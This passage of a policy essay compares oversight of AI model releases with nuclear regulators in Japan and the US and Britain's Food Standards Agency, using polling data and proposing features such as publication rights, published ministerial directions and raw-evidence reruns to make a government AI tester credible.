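Nuclear regulators also keep some information secret. The US regulator eventually published requirements similar to the B.5.b measures but kept the detailed guidance secret. A regulator can often publish a conclusion without the details, but this is harder in cryptography, where merely announcing a weakness may encourage others to look for it.

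More worryingly, VandeHei says that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If the account is right, the American government has more power over releases in practice than its voluntary agreements suggest. The NSA also has plenty of technical staff and isn't responsible for promoting the AI industry. But outsiders can't know why the government stopped one model and allowed another, so they have no good grounds for trusting its decisions, even if all of them were correct.

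### Whether there is trust to lose

Confidence in Japan's nuclear rules was low even before the accident, but about half of people had no clear view. Americans seem to have made up their minds about AI earlier. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67 per cent had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively", according to The Next Web. In the same survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly".

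The companies' leaders did worse in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that September, where 74 per cent of respondents answered "not so much" or "none at all" when asked how much they trusted them. Politicians are not widely trusted on AI either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 23 per cent trusted the Democrats to do a better job of handling AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

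Distrust of the government also depends on who is in office. Democrats used to have more confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, and now they have less. A testing center that answers to the commerce secretary may gain or lose public trust at every election without changing anything it does.

Other countries have more trust to lose. Pew surveyed 25 of them in spring 2025, and IT-Online reports that a median of 55 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32 per cent did not. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports medians of 53 per cent for the EU, 37 for the United States and 27 for China. The EU's figure is encouraging for the European AI Office, but the survey took place more than a year before the Office could enforce anything. People were trusting the EU's reputation,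 much as many Japanese people had trusted that their reactors were safe, and one badly handled accident could change their minds.

American regulators may have more trust to gain than to lose. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry were picked by 48 per cent, a new federal agency by 33 per cent and AI companies by 21 per cent. People seem to value independence, but "independent experts" is an attractive phrase, and respondents might answer differently if they were told who paid the experts.

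None of these results concerns the center in the Commerce Department or Britain's institute by name. British pollsters have asked about the companies instead. For example, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asks whether AI companies can control their models and prevent their use for hacking. Japanese pollsters also didn't ask about NISA by name.

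### What strict regulation costs

Some people draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, which is that regulators made a useful technology too expensive. Japan's experience gives this view some support, since the 2013 rules cost the power companies tens of billions of dollars.

Regulation was only one of the reasons reactors in the United States became much more expensive to build from the 1970s. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

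Closing reactors can also cause deaths. Japan replaced its nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, electricity prices rose, and people used less heating in cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. The equivalent harm in AI would be that benefits such as new medical treatments arrive late or not at all.

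*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against loosening AI rules and claims that early regulation of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. This claim is a poor answer to the objection about cost, because controls on weapons are weak evidence of what a licensing system would cost a civilian industry.

The first part of Japan's nuclear shutdown resulted from the Fukushima accident and the loss of trust, not from strict regulation. Japanese reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident, political leaders and local communities were reluctant to let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, more than a year before the NRA's strict rules took effect. The NRA's reviews then prolonged the shutdown, as did court cases and local opposition. But if people had trusted NISA's assurance that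 the other reactors were safe, some could probably have restarted much sooner.

A trustworthy regulator can't guarantee that the public will keep accepting the technology. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and its last three in 2023, largely because of the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, which German regulators didn't oversee. An AI disaster in one country could similarly turn people against AI in another, even if the regulator there had done its job.

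Still, AI companies that want to avoid heavy regulation have a reason to accept a credible regulator before an accident. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of Americans already wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. After a serious accident, that share would probably grow, and people would be less likely to believe a company, or a regulator that lacked independence, when it said development could safely resume.

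## Features that could make a dependent AI regulator credible

A regulator's approval is evidence that a system is safe only to the extent that the regulator is able and willing to catch unsafe ones. A captured regulator misses many unsafe systems or lets them through, so its approval provides little evidence of safety.

Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are unsafe, and approves all 900 safe ones. If it catches 90 per cent of the unsafe systems, it also approves the 10 it misses, so about 1.1 per cent of approved systems are unsafe (10 ÷ 910). If it catches only 20 per cent, it approves 80 unsafe systems, and the unsafe share is about 8.2 per cent (80 ÷ 980).

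Without a regulator, 10 per cent of systems would be unsafe. The strong regulator's approval therefore cuts the risk to about a ninth of that, while the weak one's hardly changes it. But the public can't tell the two approvals apart, because it can't see what share of unsafe systems each regulator catches. The number of refusals doesn't reveal this either, since the weak regulator refuses 20 systems in 1,000 and a strong one would refuse about as many if only 22 were unsafe.

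An outside body could estimate the regulator's catch rate by slipping five systems with serious hidden flaws into its ordinary work. A regulator that catches 90 per cent of flaws would find at least four of the five about 92 per cent of the time, and one that catches 20 per cent would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. But this test can only include kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of, and it doesn't show whether the regulator would speak up about a real flaw that embarrassed its minister. To judge that, people have to look at how the regulator is set up and how it has behaved.

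### Britain's Food Standards Agency

Britain faced this problem with food in the 1990s, when its agriculture ministry had to both promote farming and keep food safe. During an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, experts called British beef "perfectly safe". The human form of the disease had killed over 80 people by the end of 2000, and the public no longer trusted the government or its experts, according to Prospect's *John Krebs* (2006). When Krebs, a zoologist, asked about running a new food agency, the health secretary told him that he saw only drawbacks in the job.

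The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. A board runs it instead of a minister, but it still depends on politicians because ministers appoint the board and governments contribute to its budget, which the agency puts at about £140 million a year.

The Food Standards Agency's most unusual protection is its right to publish. *Food Standards Act 1999, Section 19* (1999) lets the agency publish its advice to ministers, the results of its monitoring and any other information it holds, "whatever its source". It must first consider whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest, and it can't publish anything that would breach data protection law, other statutes or court orders. According to the official notes on the *Food Standards Act 1999* (1999), ministers may reject the agency's advice but would normally be expected to explain why. A minister can therefore overrule the agency, but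 would find it hard to do so without the public finding out.

The agency also makes its food policy at public board meetings. Krebs (2005), looking back on five years as its first chairman, wrote that 50 to 100 people usually came, and that 1,800 more watched his last meeting online.

The share of people who were very or fairly confident in the agency's work on food safety rose at first, from 50 per cent in 2000 to 60 per cent in 2002, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003). But only about a third thought its information was independent and unbiased, and 28 per cent thought it reflected the government's views. At least a quarter of the public must therefore have been confident in the agency without clearly regarding it as independent.

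Later figures are hard to compare. *Food safety less of a concern in UK now than decade ago* (Food Safety News, 2012) reported that 64 per cent trusted the Food Standards Agency to do its job. In summer 2025 the figure was 79 per cent among people who knew something about the agency, according to *Food and You 2* (Food Standards Agency, 2026). But the agency's online survey, *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026), found only 60 to 64 per cent between April and June 2026, again among people who knew something about it. Much of that gap probably comes from the survey methods. *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker* (Bryson and Purdon, 2010) pointed out that questions about "trust" and "confidence" in the agency gave different levels and trends, partly because they used different answer scales.

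All these figures since 2002 are at least 60 per cent, which is good for an agency created in response to a scandal. But the agency doesn't deserve all the credit. *Recuperating from BSE* (2006) argues that trust in British food recovered partly because supermarkets gained more control over their suppliers.

The right to publish didn't stop a new government from moving nutrition policy in England to the health ministry in 2010, nor did it make the agency seem neutral to everyone. The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* reports that an official review in 2005 was mostly favourable but found that the agency's support for genetically modified food and its attacks on organic food had reduced confidence in it. The newspaper's Sunday edition had long criticised the agency on both points.

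The trust figures also don't measure what share of problems the agency catches. In January 2013, Irish officials, not British ones, announced that they had found horse meat in supermarket beef burgers.

### Independence from ministers and companies

A protected appointment gives a director a fixed term and allows dismissal only for reasons set out in law, such as misconduct. It would have helped at NISA, where the head changed about every two years and could hope for promotion in METI. But this protection also makes a poor director hard to remove.

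Governments can get round this protection by appointing somebody compliant. *Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) found that ministers appoint almost all the leaders of the British public bodies it examined, with wide discretion. Governments can also ignore the protection. The American rule that Bacon-Dussault described allows removal only for cause, but in June 2025 Donald Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said there had been no cause.

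Ministers rarely need to dismiss anyone if they can say privately what they want, as METI's officials could when they met the NRA's staff about reactor lifetimes. One remedy is to allow ministers to direct the regulator only in writing, and to require the regulator to publish each direction within a few days. This slows ordinary business, but it lets outsiders see which minister asked for what.

For example, government pressure on the Food Standards Agency was recently made public. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Food Standards Agency (FSA) economic growth goals* (2026) set out five goals that the department had agreed with the agency. One is a new approach to regulating large food businesses, which working groups of industry representatives are to help design. The agency replied in *FSA approach to growth* (2026) that its main objective was to safeguard public health.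 Because the goals are published, people who think they go too far can at least read them and object.

A minister's direction to a regulator can do harm even if it is published. A 2022 law lets British ministers set the strategy of the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections. Spotlight on Corruption's *Elections watchdog risks authoritarian capture if independence not restored* argues that this power breaches international standards, even though ministers use it openly. Ministers can also avoid a publication rule by phoning the regulator, unless officials have to record the calls.

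Multi-year funding makes it harder to punish a regulator for one unwelcome report. The Treasury sets the budget of the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official economic forecaster, several years ahead for this reason. An AI tester's budget would need room to grow, because the price of computing and experts could easily exceed a fixed grant. A government could also add work without adding money, as happened at NISA, and this would have much the same effect as a cut.

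Limits on moving between the regulator and industry address a different temptation, the hope of a job with a company an official oversees. A rule as strict as the one for the NRA's commissioners could leave an AI regulator with hardly anyone who has trained a frontier model. It would be better to hire such people but keep them away from their former employer's models, require them to give up their shares in it, and pay them for a waiting period before they return to industry. The waiting period should also cover consultancies and grants to friendly institutes, since a company can use these to reward a helpful official.

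### Expertise and evidence

Higher pay is the most straightforward way for a regulator to get experts who can check a company's claims themselves. American banking regulators can pay more than the ordinary civil-service scale because they compete with banks for staff. An AI regulator could do the same, though this would annoy other civil servants and still not match the top offers from AI companies. A hostile government could also weaken the agency without cutting salaries, by stopping it from hiring.

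Staff also need to stay long enough to learn the work, which NISA's officials usually didn't. But inspectors who stay in one posting for long can become friendly with the people they inspect. The American nuclear regulator has long handled this by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after several years. An AI regulator could similarly keep its staff but rotate them between companies. This works badly if only two or three companies matter, because inspectors will soon be back with the same people.

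At Hamaoka, the company chose which evidence the NRA saw, and even experts can't judge evidence they don't have. A regulator therefore needs the power to obtain raw evidence, including results a company decided not to submit, and to rerun tests itself. The US Food and Drug Administration works roughly this way. It gets data on individual patients from drug trials and can redo the company's analysis instead of relying on a summary.

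AI testers could copy another of the Food Standards Agency's methods. The agency typically had about 50 surveys of particular foods under way at a time, according to the National Audit Office. It checked food on sale in shops, so it didn't need the manufacturer to choose the sample. An AI regulator could likewise test the public version of a model through ordinary accounts and compare the results with those the company reported before release. These tests can't prevent a bad release, but they could show that a company had tested a safer version than it sold.

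Reruns take computing power and skilled staff, and a regulator that held copies of frontier models would be an attractive target for thieves. It could avoid some of that risk by running the tests on the company's premises. Companies could still evade the power by never recording inconvenient results, so the law would have to require them to keep a record of every run. They could also send far more material than anyone can read. Random sampling is the best remedy for that, and it would probably have exposed Chubu Electric.

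### Disclosure

Many public bodies in Britain lack a publication right like the Food Standards Agency's. Lab News' *UK science institutions ‘vulnerable’ to political interference, warns report* (2025) reports that, of the 24 bodies Pagel and colleagues studied, one in five had restrictions on what they could publish, such as needing a minister's approval, and one in three had no basis in an Act of Parliament.

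For AI, the main drawback of a publication right is that companies may share less with a tester that can publish what it learns. This is a serious problem while access is voluntary, but a much smaller one once the law requires it. Some findings would also help attackers, so the agency should have to weigh confidentiality before publishing, as it does under the food law, but still make the final decision itself. A timid agency can still avoid using the right by always finding a reason not to publish.

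Fixed release dates help a timid regulator, because its findings are published unless somebody acts to stop them. Britain's statisticians announce in advance when they will release official figures, which makes it hard for ministers to hold back bad news. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI regulator could combine the two by publishing its conclusion on a set date and the details after the company has had time to act.

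A hurried report may contain mistakes. People can also delay the date from which a deadline is counted, as the NRA did for the anti-terrorism facilities. For example, they could call a finished test "preliminary".

Meeting records let outsiders see who tried to influence a decision. An AI regulator should record its contacts with ministers, officials and companies, to avoid the gap that the NRA's rules long had. Some people will speak less frankly as a result, and others will settle matters beforehand at informal meetings such as lunches. If a clear rule covers those meetings, officials who break it at least take a personal risk.

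A published dissent shows that somebody competent disagreed, as Akira Ishiwatari did over reactor lifetimes. Commissions can publish dissents easily because their members vote. In an office with one director, the law could let any senior scientist attach a signed objection to a report. Some of these objections would be wrong, and companies would quote objections in court. A director could also prevent objections by hiring people who never disagree, so several years without any dissent would be a bad sign.

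Readers need to know why a report has gaps. American freedom-of-information law requires agencies to mark how much they have removed and which legal exemption they relied on. Outside assessors at AI companies can already disclose some of the restrictions on their reports, but a stronger rule would require a reason for each redaction and let an independent referee read the full text. Without such a rule, almost any redaction could be justified as "commercially sensitive". The referee would need security clearance and technical help, which makes this one of the more expensive features.

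Finally, outsiders have to review the regulator. NISA postponed the follow-up to its only peer review and never held it, so reviews need a date that the host can't move and a public reply to each recommendation. EU law now requires member states to invite a peer review of parts of their nuclear regulation at least every ten years, but it lets them choose the parts, so a regulator could hide its weakest work. Ten years is also far too long for AI, and every two years seems more sensible. That would strain a small agency, and few qualified reviewers work for neither an AI company nor a friendly foreign tester.

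An outside body can review a regulator without being invited. The National Audit Office, for example, can use its own legal powers to examine the Food Standards Agency and report to Parliament. Its staff aren't food scientists, though, so this kind of review is better at finding muddled priorities than bad science.

### Whether openness raises trust

Experiments suggest that openness raises trust a little, and only in some cases. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues gave 1,546 Dutch adults information about a regulator of education, health care or financial markets. Some read only a general description, while others also read about a decision to punish a rule-breaker or be lenient. Some of this second group were also told how or why the regulator had decided. Learning about the decision raised trust in the education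 and health regulators but not in the financial one. Explaining the reasons had a clearer advantage over other kinds of openness only for the education regulator.

Other results are less encouraging. *Transparency and trust* reports three experiments in which openness didn't raise trust in a government organisation and could lower it if people were disappointed by how open the organisation was. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Americans who were reminded of their right to request government documents trusted agencies no more than others did, and perhaps slightly less. Evidently, people aren't much reassured just by knowing that somebody else might use such a right.

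How a regulator responds to a failure also matters. In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) presented 1,568 Danish adults with cases in which the media accused a regulator of being too lenient or too strict, and the regulator stayed silent, made an excuse, justified itself, apologised or promised to act. Replying generally worked better than silence. The researchers had expected admissions of responsibility to work best, but justifications and plans to put things right seemed most effective, and the results varied between regulators.

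That finding is slightly worrying, because a regulator can write a good justification for a bad decision. It also fits Japan's experience, where officials said too little about the radiation forecasts, so people assumed the worst.

Legal powers also seem to have a small effect on trust. The Brechner Center's *Study* summarises research in several European countries in which people trusted regulators slightly more if the regulators could impose large fines. The effect differed between countries.

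These experiments measure how people react to a short text, not how they would feel about an agency after years of dealing with it or after an accident. None of the experiments described here concerns AI. They are also a poor guide to whether openness is worthwhile, because publishing a bad regulator's records ought to reduce trust in it. The better reason for openness is that it makes a regulator's mistakes and favours easier to find.

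### A dangerous finding one week before a launch

A testing office inside a ministry could discover, a week before a new AI model's planned release, that a simple trick makes the model give serious help with biological weapons. The minister might already have praised the model in a speech, because its developer is about to build a large data centre in the country.

If the office has none of the features described above, an alarming test result could be played down, probably without anyone ordering a cover-up. The director tells the minister's staff about the result, and the company replies that the test was unrealistic. An adviser suggests more testing before anyone causes alarm. The launch goes ahead, and three months later the office publishes the finding in an appendix to a long report.

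Each feature changes a different part of this story.

| Feature | What changes during the week | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Protected appointment and funding | The director can argue without risking the job or the budget | Little, if the argument stays private |
| Written, published directions | The minister must sign an order for silence or give no order | Some, if the minister won't sign |
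| Raw evidence and reruns | The office can check the company's objection | Some, if the company accepts the result |
| Publication right | The office can warn the public before Tuesday | Delay is likely |
| Release date fixed before the launch | The warning comes out unless somebody stops it | Delay is likely |
| Meeting records, dissents, redaction reasons and peer review | Little, though people know that others may read the file later | Little this time |
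| Power to halt a release | The office orders a delay | The launch stops, unless a minister can overrule the office |

The regulator's right to publish warnings may work even if the regulator never uses it. A company that knows a warning could be published has a strong reason to postpone the launch voluntarily and fix the problem. The minister also has to consider how the speech would look after a warning. But the right is much weaker if the regulator can't rerun the test, because the public would then hear two experts contradict each other and have no way to choose between them.

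A week is also very short. In six food cases the National Audit Office examined, the Food Standards Agency took between 17 days and ten months to respond after identifying a problem. An AI tester would need to have a procedure ready. It could, for example, publish a brief notice that it had found a serious danger and advised a delay, without describing the trick.

The office might be wrong, and a false alarm could cost the company a lot of money and make people ignore the next warning. That is a good reason to keep the halt short, perhaps two weeks, while a second team repeats the test. The office should still make the decision, because the minister knows less about the model and has more to lose from a delay.

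Protected appointments and funding look unimportant in the table because their main effect comes later. If the director publishes the warning and the company postpones the launch, an angry minister could replace the director, merge the office with another or give its budget to somebody else. The next director would remember that when deciding whether to publish a warning about another dangerous model.

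### What can replace formal independence

A right to publish comes closest to replacing formal independence. The Food Standards Agency has gained a fair amount of trust even though ministers appoint its board and governments fund it. An official speaking for the agency told a Canadian parliamentary committee that working in public helps support its independence, according to openparliament.ca. This makes sense because a minister who wants a different decision has to ask for it in public. Fixed release dates and published directions strengthen this effect.

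None of these features fully protects a regulator from a government that doesn't mind bad publicity. Pagel and colleagues point to Trump's second term, in which ideological appointments, budget cuts and restrictions on sharing information quickly weakened American agencies. Much of this happened in public view, but that didn't stop it. Legal protection may not stop it either, as Hanson's dismissal shows, but it gives a dismissed official grounds to sue.

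The right to publish has to be written into law, because a later minister can withdraw a ministry's promise that its tester can publish freely. The Food Standards Agency's right has lasted more than 25 years because Parliament would have to vote to remove it. The right to publish is the best substitute for formal independence, but it needs some of the same legal protection.

A regulator needs independence as well as expertise, because a skilled office that lacks independence may find a danger and have to keep quiet about it. An independent regulator still needs expertise and raw evidence, as the NRA learned at Hamaoka. Peer review is too slow to help with a particular launch, but after a few years it may reveal that a regulator never disagrees with its minister.

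Outside assessors whom companies hire or host could get some of the same protection by contract. A company could pay several years of fees into a fund it can't withdraw from, promise access for the same period and give up control over the conclusions. The assessor could then displease the company without losing income. But the company would still decide whether to sign another contract, and the contract would let the assessor halt a release only if the company had agreed to that too.

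Ministers could announce now, without waiting for a law, that their AI tester will publish its main conclusions before each launch and that they will put any instructions they give it in writing. A later government could break those promises, but it would have to do so in public, and polling for Pagel and colleagues found that Britons overwhelmingly support the right of expert bodies to publish. If the tester then used that freedom to contradict its own minister, this would be better evidence of its independence than its formal structure.
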